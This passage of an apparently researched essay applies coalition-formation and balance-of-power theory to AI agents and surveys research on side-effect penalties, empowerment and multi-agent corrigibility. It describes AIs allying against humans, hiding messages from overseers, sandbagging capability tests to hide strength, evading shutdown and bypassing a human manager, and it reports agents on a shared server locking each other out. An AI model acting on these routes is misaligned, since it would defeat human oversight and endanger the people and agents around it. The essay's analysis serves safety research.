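The Emergence World towns, where a 70% vote of the ten agents could delete one of them, allow a rough comparison with the model. With equal votes and that threshold, the model's stable group sizes are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, so eight agents should have voted out the other two, but the Claude and Gemini towns kept all ten. The model assumes that every agent sees a gain in having fewer neighbours and acts on it. The agents in these towns either saw no gain or didn't act on it.

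### Purges in the Politburo and in the laboratory

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Union. Of the 40 people who joined it between 1919 and 1952, 28 had died by the end of that period, 17 of them executed by the Politburo's own decision. After two members killed themselves in the late 1930s, 11 current or former members were executed in less than a year.

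In the paper's invented example, a coalition has five members with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. It is self-enforcing because the strongest member has slightly less than half of the total power of 42. If any of the other four dies, the strongest member has a majority and removes the rest. If the strongest member dies instead, the three weakest have a combined power of 12 against 10 and remove the remaining member. The paper interprets Lavrentiy Beria's fall in the same way. He became the most powerful politician in the Soviet Union when Stalin died in March 1953, and fellow Politburo members removed him four months later.

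The story fits well, but Acemoglu and colleagues chose the powers after they knew what had happened, and they admit that Soviet politics was much more complicated. Terror, ideology and Stalin's decisions could explain the same deaths.

Laboratory evidence fits the model less well. In a game played for money at the University of Hawaii, three players had powers of 20, 35 and 45. The model predicts that all three will stay together, for the same reason as Agents 3, 4 and 5. They did so in only about 30% of early games and 40% of later ones. The weakest player often accepted an offer to form a pair, and the stronger partner then usually took everything. Players improved with practice, so the theory may describe experienced players better than beginners.

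The weaker agents' safety depends on foresight. Agent 3 has to see that if it helps Agent 4 remove Agent 5, it will be removed next. If it doesn't, the group breaks up even though it is self-enforcing in theory, and Agent 5 is removed first despite making no mistake.

### Buying survival with resources

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each agent's power is fixed, so winners don't become stronger by eliminating others. Between states, and probably between AI agents, a winner can use the resources it seizes. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* finds that when power depends on each member's share of the resources, groups in some cases stop being self-enforcing. For example, if Agents 3 and 4 could remove Agent 5 and divide its power so that each had exactly 6, neither could remove the other afterwards, so Agent 3 would no longer have a reason to refuse to help remove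 Agent 5.

An older theory of international politics is built on resources of this kind. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first, and that they consider what each war or alliance would lead to. In a balance of power, states keep each other from dominating. Niou and Ordeshook say a system has *system stability* if no state faces elimination, and *resource stability* if no state faces even a loss of resources.

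In this theory, a state with more than half of all resources can conquer the rest. System stability requires every state to be essential, meaning that it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose without it. Resource stability is much stricter and requires one state to have exactly half of the resources.

Suppose states X, Y and Z have 3, 4 and 5 units. Any two can defeat the third, so all are essential. X and Y threaten to attack Z and divide its 5 units. Neither will accept a division that leaves the other with more than half of the 12 units, so each would have to end up with 6. Z can save itself by giving Y 2 units before the attack.

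| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After X and Y attack Z | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After Z pays Y instead | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Y gets as much from the payment as it would have got from the war, so it has no reason to attack. X gets nothing and can't defeat Z without Y.

The position then stops changing. Y can't conquer X and Z while they stand together, because their combined units match its 6. They will do so, because if either let Y gain even slightly, Y would have more than half and could conquer both. X also has reason not to attack Z, since a desperate Z could give what it has left to Y, which would then conquer X.

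Z has survived, but it has lost 40% of its resources. If it needed 4 units to function, it would now be below its floor. System stability therefore does not guarantee coexistence as defined here, unless every agent's floor is close to zero. Coexistence does not require resource stability, because an agent well above its floor can lose some resources and still function.

Both theories predict that three parties with powers 3, 4 and 5 all survive. If there is a fourth party with power 6, Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that the other three expel it. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, all four are essential because each is needed in some winning coalition: 6 and 4, 6 and 5, or 3, 4 and 5. When the other three threaten the party with 6, it can give 4 units to the party with 5, which then has 9, exactly half the total. The party that gave up the units keeps only 2, but it survives because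 it can transfer power, which Acemoglu and colleagues' model does not allow.

A party that no coalition needs can't escape this way. If a state with 1 unit joins the original three, the total is 13. Any two of the larger states can win without it, and giving away its only unit wouldn't bring any of them to half the total.

The first version of the theory assumes that coalitions can make agreements. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) removed outside enforcement and found that a balance of power can still protect every state in at least one abstract world, which they compare to the frictionless planes in introductory physics. The result shows that survival without an enforcer is possible, but gives little indication of how often real conditions allow it.

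### Growth and preventive war

The frozen position lasts only while everyone's resources stay the same or grow at the same rate. Suppose Z has given units to Y, leaving X with 3, Y with 6 and Z with 3, and Y then grows by 10% while the others don't grow. Y now has 6.6 of the 12.6 units, which is more than half. X and Z can predict this, but they can't stop it by force because before Y grows they have 6 units between them and Y also has 6. If X was growing slowly, Z would have been safer giving units to X, though bringing X up to half would have taken 3 units instead of 2.

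Growth can also turn a safe position into a reason for war. In the starting position, X, Y and Z have 3, 4 and 5 units. If Z is going to grow by 60% next period, it will then have 8 units to the others' combined 7 and can conquer them. X and Y can defeat Z today, by 7 units to 5. Each may fear that the other will betray it after a joint attack, but if they wait, Z will conquer them. Two AIs face the same commitment problem when one is about to get an upgrade, except that here a third party can decide which side wins.

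Z could prevent the attack by giving X only 0.4 units now. Z's remaining 4.6 units would grow to 7.36, slightly less than the 7.4 that X and Y would have together. But if Z kept growing at the same rate, it would have to give away more each time. A fast-growing agent that wants to avoid a preventive attack has to keep sharing its growth, and the others have to be able to see that it does.

### What changes when the members are AI agents

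Neither theory mentions AI agents, so applying them to AI is inference. Some of their assumptions seem to fit well enough, since computing time and money can be divided and transferred, and two agents can often do together what one can't do alone. Other assumptions fit badly, and in several cases an ability that would make two agents safer with each other makes a third less safe.

The ability to make binding promises can lead some members of a coalition to expel another. Agents 3, 4 and 5 coexist because no two of them can promise not to turn on each other after removing the third. If Agents 3 and 4 could bind themselves, by reading each other's code or building a joint enforcer, they would have a majority (7 out of 12) and could safely remove Agent 5. Agent 3's share of the resources would then rise from 25% to 43%. All three could make a binding agreement instead, but any two would each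 get more by expelling the third. Binding promises therefore protect everyone only if the agreement includes everyone, or if the enforcer refuses to enforce agreements against outsiders.

Agents that share a model may not need promises. If Agents 3 and 4 run on the same model and trust each other for that reason, they can act as a bloc with a power of 7. But copies of a model don't necessarily trust each other, as the older Claude models showed when they fought on Anthropic's server. Because similar agents may reason alike, they may all choose restraint or all choose betrayal. An outsider would need to know which to judge whether it is safe, and it can't learn that from the number of agents.

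Copying also makes it harder to tell who counts as a member. Splitting one agent into ten doesn't add power if the copies share the same computers, and they count as one player if they act together. The size result therefore applies to the number of blocs rather than the number of running programs. A server with fifteen agents from two developers might behave like a group of two, which is the least stable size.

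An agent could be more likely to be switched off if a rival holds a backup of it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume, to keep the model manageable, that nobody returns after elimination. Suppose instead that Agent 4 helps to remove Agent 3 but keeps a copy of it. If Agent 5 later turns on Agent 4, Agent 4 can restart Agent 3, and the two have 7 against 5. This makes it safer for Agent 4 to take part in the removal, provided it could restart Agent 3 quickly and give it the computing resources to run. If a neutral party held the backup and always restored it, the agent would be less likely to be switched off, because removing it would achieve nothing.

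Hidden strength is probably the most serious problem. States tend to exaggerate their power when they bargain, but in a group that expels its strongest members, agents do better to look weak. If the newcomer with a power of 6 appears to have a power of 4.5, the group expels Agent 5 instead. The remaining three, with powers of 3, 4 and 6, are still self-enforcing. But if a newcomer with a power of 8 appeared to have 4.5, it would be left with Agents 3 and 4 and could remove both, because their combined power is only 7. Agents could hide their strength more easily if they could deliberately fail the tests used to measure it.

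Transfers also work differently, because an agent can share knowledge without losing it. Suppose Z, with 5 units, teaches Y a technique that raises Y's power from 4 to 8. The total rises to 16, and Y has exactly half. Z has secured the same frozen balance as before without losing any power. But Y is now much stronger, so any mistake in measuring the balance would be more dangerous. Niou and Ordeshook's balance requires one party to have exactly half, and the abilities of AI systems are much harder to measure than territory or the size of an army.

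### AIs against humans, or AIs with humans

Which coalitions form matters for a proposal to control powerful AIs by playing them off against each other. If AIs don't share human goals, they may not share each other's either. People could then have one AI supervise another and reward the supervisor for reporting misconduct. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay in an online AI safety forum, argues that the AIs would side with each other instead.

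The essay first describes three technical ways AIs could form an alliance. Very capable AIs might all come to reason in similar ways, so that each could predict the others' decisions without communicating. They might agree to build a successor that serves all their goals, as in the mergers already described, while humans couldn't check its goals. Or they might use ordinary text and code to hide messages that only another AI could read.

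The essay's main argument is that powerful parties can talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to weaker ones. In the essay's example, two rival industrial nations both want to colonise a tribe, which offers one of them help against the other. Before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations meet many times, use the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip, and settle on a deal that leaves the tribe out. They still hate each other, but the tribe wasn't at enough of the meetings to defend its interests.

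A commenter objected that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that local peoples sided with one or another. The essay's author asked how often the colonised ended up better off as a result, especially when they tried to play both sides. The commenter answered that they generally may not have, but that outcomes varied greatly. In North America, the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of which colonisers they allied with. Both points can be true, because an alliance with a stronger power may be much better than no alliance and still end badly.

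The same commenter also thought the essay had argued against too weak a position, since some AIs would probably share human goals in part and could form a natural coalition around humanity, with the others allied against them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the related point in *The Polarity Problem* that even if there are several superintelligent AIs and most don't share human goals, people may keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

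Acemoglu and colleagues' model allows a rough test of that hope. In the test, humanity is one player with a power of 3, and the AIs are much stronger players with no loyalty to anyone.

| AIs' powers | Who remains under majority rule |
|---|---|
| 48 and 50 | Both AIs and humanity |
| 40 and 50 | Only the AI with 50 |
| 48, 49 and 50 | The AIs with 48 and 49, and humanity |
| 40, 45 and 50 | All three AIs, without humanity |

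In the first row, humanity has about 3% of the power and is still safe. The weaker AI has a reason to refuse to help remove humanity, because it would be removed next. In the third row, two AIs prefer humanity to a third AI as their partner because humanity takes a smaller share. (Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that small states were similarly attractive partners after major wars because they could help contain a large state but couldn't become dominant themselves.) In the second and fourth rows, humanity is too weak to make up the difference between any two AIs, so no coalition needs it. Having more power than the gap between two rival AIs protects humanity in the model, but one AI's sudden improvement could widen that gap at any time.

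The argument that faster communication between AIs endangers humanity has to assume that it leads to binding commitments, for example through an enforcer both AIs can check. In the model, the order in which members make proposals doesn't affect who remains. Talking more often doesn't bring two AIs closer to trusting each other if they can still break every promise. If the AIs with 48 and 50 can bind themselves to each other, they no longer need humanity, and the result in the first row changes.

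Humans have some advantages over other AIs as partners for an AI. They have courts and governments with a record of keeping agreements, whereas AIs planning to seize power together would have to trust partners who have already shown they will conspire. Humans can also make offers openly, and a single AI that accepted could expose the rest. An AI that gains little from extra resources might settle for a modest but safe reward.

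Those advantages shrink as the AIs become more capable. People would have to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others, and they might eventually be unable to follow the evidence. They might also refuse to offer enough, or fail to convince an AI that later governments would honour the deal. The AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises if they could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after a takeover. That would be the kind of balance of power Niou and Ordeshook describe, with humanity as a party that no coalition needs.

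## Agents designed to leave others their options

A balance of power protects a weak agent only while stronger ones need it. Designers could instead try to build agents with less reason to disable others. Researchers have proposed penalizing an agent for changing what is possible, rewarding it for widening another agent's choices, and giving it goals it can fully satisfy. Most of this work aims to protect people and their property from AI, but the formulas would work the same way between AI agents.

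### Charging for lost options

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from the problem that designers often give an agent the wrong reward. They can correct it later, but not if the agent has already broken something irreplaceable. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task, and charges it for actions that change how well it could achieve them:

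penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the agent could earn 4 and 6 on two auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 2 and 7 after some action. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3. Dividing by 10 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a deduction of about 0.2.

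The main experiment used five small grids and, by default, 30 auxiliary goals drawn at random. In each grid, the agent had to avoid one of the following: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a vase it had rescued back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet already on its way to someone. Turner and colleagues also tested variants of the method, an ordinary learning agent, and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach.

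| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, looking only one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
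| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary learner | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, although none was specifically about crates or people. The goals were defined over every state of the grid, and each state included the person's position, so removing the person made many states permanently unreachable.

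The one-step version failed the off-switch test because it missed delayed effects. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. Full AUP avoids this error by simulating several steps of inaction. An agent that could start a program today to delete a rival's account tomorrow would need the same kind of check.

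### The price of a blocked cell

AUP measures the agent's own abilities, so it protects others only indirectly. If none of the auxiliary goals involves a rival's machine, wiping that machine brings no penalty. To protect the rival directly, designers can penalize the agent for options the rival loses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows this because any score can replace the Q-values in its method. The method also adjusts λ while the agent runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

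Suppose a shortcut earns an agent 10 and blocks three of another agent's nine cells, while a detour earns 8 and blocks none. With a penalty of w per blocked cell, the shortcut is worth 10 − 3w. When w is above 2/3, that is less than 8, so the agent takes the detour.

At a penalty of 0.7, the shortcut is worth 7.9. But a shortcut that blocked only two cells would be worth 8.6, and the agent would take it. If a shortcut like that came up every day, the other agent would have one cell left after four days. Each day's penalty covers only the cells blocked that day, because AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

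Comparing with the starting state would prevent this gradual loss. The agent would be penalized 1.4 every day for the first two cells but gain 2 only once, so it would be worse off by the second day. However, the starting-state version failed the pallet test because it penalizes the agent for every change, including changes that were already under way. With several agents, it could penalize one for what another did.

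Any fixed penalty also fails if the reward for the shortcut is large enough. If the reward were 100 instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 30 per cell. A rule that the other agent must always keep at least, say, four cells would hold however large the reward was.

### Rewarding an agent for another's choices

A charge only discourages harm, and an agent that pays no attention to others might still leave them stuck. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible without knowing the leader's goal. They relied on instrumental convergence: if most goals benefit from having more reachable states, a helper can provide those states without knowing which goal the leader has. The helper maximises

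Σ γᵗ C(sₜ)

where C(sₜ) is the leader's choice at time t, and γ discounts the future. Franzmeyer and colleagues measured choice in three ways:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps.
- **Entropic choice** is H(Sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ), the entropy of the leader's state after n steps. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread.
- **Immediate choice** is H(π(a | sₜ)), the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much easier to calculate.

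If the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four cells, its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it has a 97% chance of ending up in one cell and a 1% chance for each of the others, its entropic choice is only about 0.24 bits, though its discrete choice is still 4.

In one grid, the leader needed the helper to stand on a switch that held a door open, and helpers that looked far enough ahead did so. In another, the leader's apple lay in a dead end, and the helper only had to stay out of the way. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance instead. The leader would have had few choices in the dead end, so keeping it out raised the helper's score, even though this made the leader's goal impossible. Helpers with a longer horizon did not block the entrance.

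A larger test used a foraging game in which two agents had to stand at an apple together to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues first checked whether the leader earned more reward when it had more immediate choice. The leader had 55.3% of the maximum possible choice and earned 94.3% of the normalised reward with a cooperative partner, compared with 19.1% and 4.0% with a partner that moved at random. A helper trained only to increase the leader's choice then did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward.

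A weakness of immediate choice is that a helper could raise its score by keeping the leader undecided. This is because a leader that has already chosen its destination has almost no entropy in its next action, even if nothing is in its way.

The helper also had no task of its own, whereas most agents that share a server do. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest combining an ordinary objective with the reward for how much choice others have. How much choice an agent would then leave others depends on the weight given to that reward, just as it depends on the weight of the penalty for blocked cells.

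### Goals that can be satisfied

An agent that has enough of something gains nothing by taking more. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, bases a set of tests on homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as water within a healthy range. An agent loses points if its level x of a resource falls below a lower threshold L or rises above an upper threshold U. In its simplest form, the score is

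score = −max(0, L − x) − max(0, x − U)

In the 12-unit example, A's payoff rose with every unit of computing time, so it gained by disabling B even after a deduction of 3 for doing so. If A instead needs between 4 and 6 units, it already gets the best possible score, 0, with six units, so disabling B can only make it worse off.

Diminishing returns, which Pihlakas recommends for open-ended goals such as making money, are less protective. They weaken A's motive to take all the computing time, but only a goal that is fully satisfied at six units removes it. Suppose A's payoff grows with the square root of its computing time and is again 18 for six units. Twelve units would be worth about 25.5, so A would still gain even if taking all twelve reduced its payoff by 3.

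Pihlakas built eight main test environments. In one, agents lose points for overeating, so an agent that eats as much as it can will fail. Others require an agent to balance food against drink, or to leave enough food to grow back. In the sharing test, an agent earns a cooperation score each time it lets another agent reach the resources. These environments can test whether an agent stops taking resources, but they don't establish that satisfied agents coexist.

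Some evidence suggests that agents can learn to keep resources near target levels. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, tested a single agent with a target of 1 for one resource and 2 for another. The paper reports that after 8,000 iterations the agent was keeping the first resource near its target and approaching the target for the second. By 14,000 iterations its behaviour had begun to level off, and both resources stayed close to their targets. Because the experiment included no other agents, it can't show whether such an agent would leave enough for others.

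An agent that has met its target may still disable another to prevent a future loss. Suppose A has its six units but estimates a 10% chance that B will later take them, which would reduce A's utility by 40. The expected loss is 4, so A would gain by disabling B if doing so reduced its utility by only 3. The target therefore has to be low enough for every agent to meet, and each agent has to be reasonably confident that it will keep meeting it. One possible remedy is to make A value B's needs as well. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explores this by linking agents' internal states.

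### What to measure, and against what

All of this depends on how designers measure options. In the shortcut example, the other agent loses a third of its cells. If each cell has a random reward between 0 and 1 and the agent can settle in the best one, its expected reward falls from 9/10 to 6/7, which is less than 5%. But if a blocked cell has the only charging point, the agent loses everything.

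Another candidate is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting state, or how much knowing the actions helps to predict the state. If an agent still reaches many different states but only because others move it there, its empowerment falls, while a count of its reachable states does not. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the actions.

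None of these measures easily detects an agent that changes what another wants. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it isn't enough for AI to do what people intend, because AI can also change their intentions. They want designers to make preserving agency an objective separate from reward, and to judge it by its long-term effects. In their simulations, AI systems drastically changed people's goals even when the AI's influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. An attacker could similarly use prompt injection to replace an AI agent's goal with someone else's while leaving its account and computing time intact.

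Loss of agency is even harder to assess in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for it in people's use of AI assistants, but transcripts usually don't show what a person truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it occurred. Mitelut and colleagues also list as a limitation that calculating the effects on everyone's agency is computationally intractable.

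A designer who only wants to keep each agent's options above a minimum can use cruder measures. On a server, it may be enough to check that each agent can log in, run its programs and use a minimum share of the machine. These checks would miss manipulation, but they would have detected the lockouts among Anthropic's coding agents.

### Whose options count?

When a program can copy itself, it is difficult to decide which agents to protect. If every copy counts as a separate agent, one developer could claim most of a server by starting a thousand copies. If the copies count only as a group, another agent could delete any one of them without penalty, even one doing a different job from the rest.

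*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a framework for judging when several agents act as if they were one agent with a single goal. This could help identify groups, but it wouldn't determine how much protection ten programs that act together should get. It would be simpler to give each user a share of the machine and let the user divide it among any number of copies.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't need a list of which things are agents. When it uses random goals defined over every state, it discourages both removing a person and wedging a crate in a corner, because either would change the AI's ability to achieve those goals. The disadvantage is that AUP may protect a crate as much as an agent.

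### Helping one agent at another's expense

Rewarding an agent for widening one user's choices can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using 5x5 grids with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither version took the bystander into account. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it did with an assistant acting at random.

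They generated 100 layouts for each level of the assistant's abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximising user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

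The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps affected the two assistants very differently. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop movements it treated as interference. The other assistant already assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. An assistant's objective can therefore matter more than its power to disable others. These percentages count how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much it lost.

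In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline. The bystander is worse off than it would be with a randomly acting assistant, which sometimes moves the box, but no worse off than with an assistant that does nothing. A designer who only wants to prevent attacks can use inaction as the baseline, but one who also wants agents to rescue each other needs a more demanding baseline.

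Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts they used. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less.

A sum also sets no minimum for the bystander. If the user goes from 9 reachable cells to 16 while the bystander drops from 9 to 3, the total still rises, from 18 to 19. An assistant that had to leave the bystander at least four reachable cells would reject this change. Once the bystander had enough, the assistant could still favour the user, so protecting the bystander might hinder the user less.

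### Would restrained agents lose?

Even if these designs work, people may stop using them. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour AI agents with weaker constraints. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. Companies will copy whichever agent does better, so even if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

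A slightly slower growth rate can leave a restrained agent far behind over time. Suppose its resources grow by 8% per period and an unrestrained agent's grow by 10%, from the same starting amount. After 100 periods, the restrained agent has about 14% of their combined resources, even if its rival never attacks it. It can fall behind sooner when the agents share resources. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that hold back from using up a common resource quickly lose out to those that don't.

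The evidence so far is mixed on whether restraint benefits the agent that shows it. Opus 4.8 was more peaceful than its predecessors in Andon Labs' vending simulations but earned less, while Zhou and colleagues' selfish hunter-gatherers did worse than those that returned favours. This suggests that restraint may be easier to sustain if it depends on how other agents behave.

In an October 2025 conversation published on the transcript archive SayIt, Plex, who works on AI safety, told Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that "boundedness is an unstable property". Plex thought that a capable system tends to seek more influence, and that companies earn more by leaving it free to do so. Tang agreed that, by default, an agent that maximises beats one that settles for enough, but thought that society could change the conditions.

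Tang's example was Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, set a deadline for phasing it out before manufacturers had affordable replacements at scale, which forced them to develop some. Tang proposed local AI stewards that care only about their own community, together with technology that makes defence easier than attack. Plex replied that the world has never held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance. Plex also argued that detecting how far a developer has departed from restraint takes much more effort than hiding it.

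Deterring agents from disabling each other seems to depend mainly on detection. In the shortcut example, an unrestrained agent gains 2 by blocking the other's cells. If inspectors catch only one such shortcut in a hundred, the fine must exceed 200 to outweigh that gain on average, and an agent with few resources may be unable to pay it. Hendrycks also sees some promise in institutions, along with better objectives and ways of inspecting the internal workings of AI systems. Agents' permanent effects on each other may be easier to detect than their goals, since someone will probably notice if a rival's account disappears.

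### When people order a shutdown

A rule against disabling other agents needs an exception, because people must be able to stop an agent that malfunctions or does harm. Suppose they ask an agent to switch off a hijacked program that can reach nine cells. If the agent is penalized 0.7 for each cell the program can no longer reach, the penalty totals 6.3, so the agent would refuse if the reward for the task were smaller. An agent rewarded for widening the program's choices has a stronger motive to prevent the shutdown, because it loses reward no matter who switches the program off.

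AUP deals with part of this problem by penalising increases as well as decreases in an agent's ability to achieve goals. If an agent expects to be shut down and evades it, its ability to achieve almost any goal is far greater than if it had done nothing. The version that penalised only decreases did not penalise this evasion and failed the off-switch test. Applied to other agents, the same approach would penalise an agent for rescuing a program that people were about to switch off. But it would also penalise an agent for freeing another agent trapped in a corner, and it would still discourage carrying out a shutdown order.

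*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can outweigh a loss on a higher one. The low-impact objective extends attainable utility preservation (AUP). Because deference ranks above it, an agent would obey a legitimate order to switch off another agent even though doing so has a large impact.

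The exception has to be narrow, because an agent could otherwise exploit it by forging an order or persuading a user to demand that a rival be shut down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from legitimate authorities, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. According to the paper, building an agent that defers to these authorities but still resists misuse is an unsolved problem. On Anthropic's shared server, for example, the user who wanted Rust had no obvious right to switch off the agent working in Go. At a minimum, a shutdown order should come from someone responsible for the agent it targets, through a channel that other agents can't write to.

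### Restraint and deference in groups

Nine restrained agents can together disable a tenth, even if each does little harm. Suppose the tenth agent has nine free cells, and each of the others gains 2 by blocking a different one. With a penalty of 0.7 for blocking a cell, each still benefits, and together they leave the tenth agent with no free cells. A penalty that rises as the tenth agent loses options would help if the nine acted in turn. If they act at once, each sees nine free cells, so someone has to keep count and allocate permissions.

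Deference to people can fail in groups too. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models an agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. An agent that is unsure whether its action would be good has a reason to wait, because the person may stop a harmful action. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that two agents that would each wait when alone may both refuse to wait when together.

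In their example, each of two agents controls an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is quite uncertain about both. A manager knows the true values and can veto either campaign, but sometimes makes mistakes. Each cell in the table gives the first agent's expected payoff, then the second's.

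| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first does better by waiting (0.49 instead of 0.48). The same is true the other way round, so each agent accepts correction when it is alone. But if both are waiting, the first can do slightly better by bypassing the manager (0.41 instead of 0.39). The second then does better by bypassing the manager too (0.10 instead of 0.03). The only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to bypass the manager, because an agent that waits risks having the manager run only the other's campaign.

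These differences are tiny and depend on the agents' opposing beliefs and the manager's mistakes. If the manager is perfectly rational and the agents know the true values, neither agent can do better than wait. An earlier version of the paper gives a starker example, in which two nations' AI systems respond to a cyber crisis. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, but if one expects the other to act, it does better by acting too. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so Agrawal and colleagues count the pair as collectively incorrigible even though both systems would prefer to wait together.

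Shen and colleagues found that alignment in general may not carry over from individual agents to groups, and *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) builds on their work. Anderson adds that training agents to resist exploitation may make them cling to their current goals and accept correction less readily.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds particular cases in which designers can avoid this failure and make agents defer by giving them suitable uncertainty about the game and about how rational the human is. Agrawal and colleagues prove more broadly that if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that each accept correction alone also do so as a group. The result can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from that sum. For example, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together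 makes it confident enough to act without asking. In the advertising example, giving each campaign its own budget would make the values additive, so neither agent would have a reason to bypass the manager.
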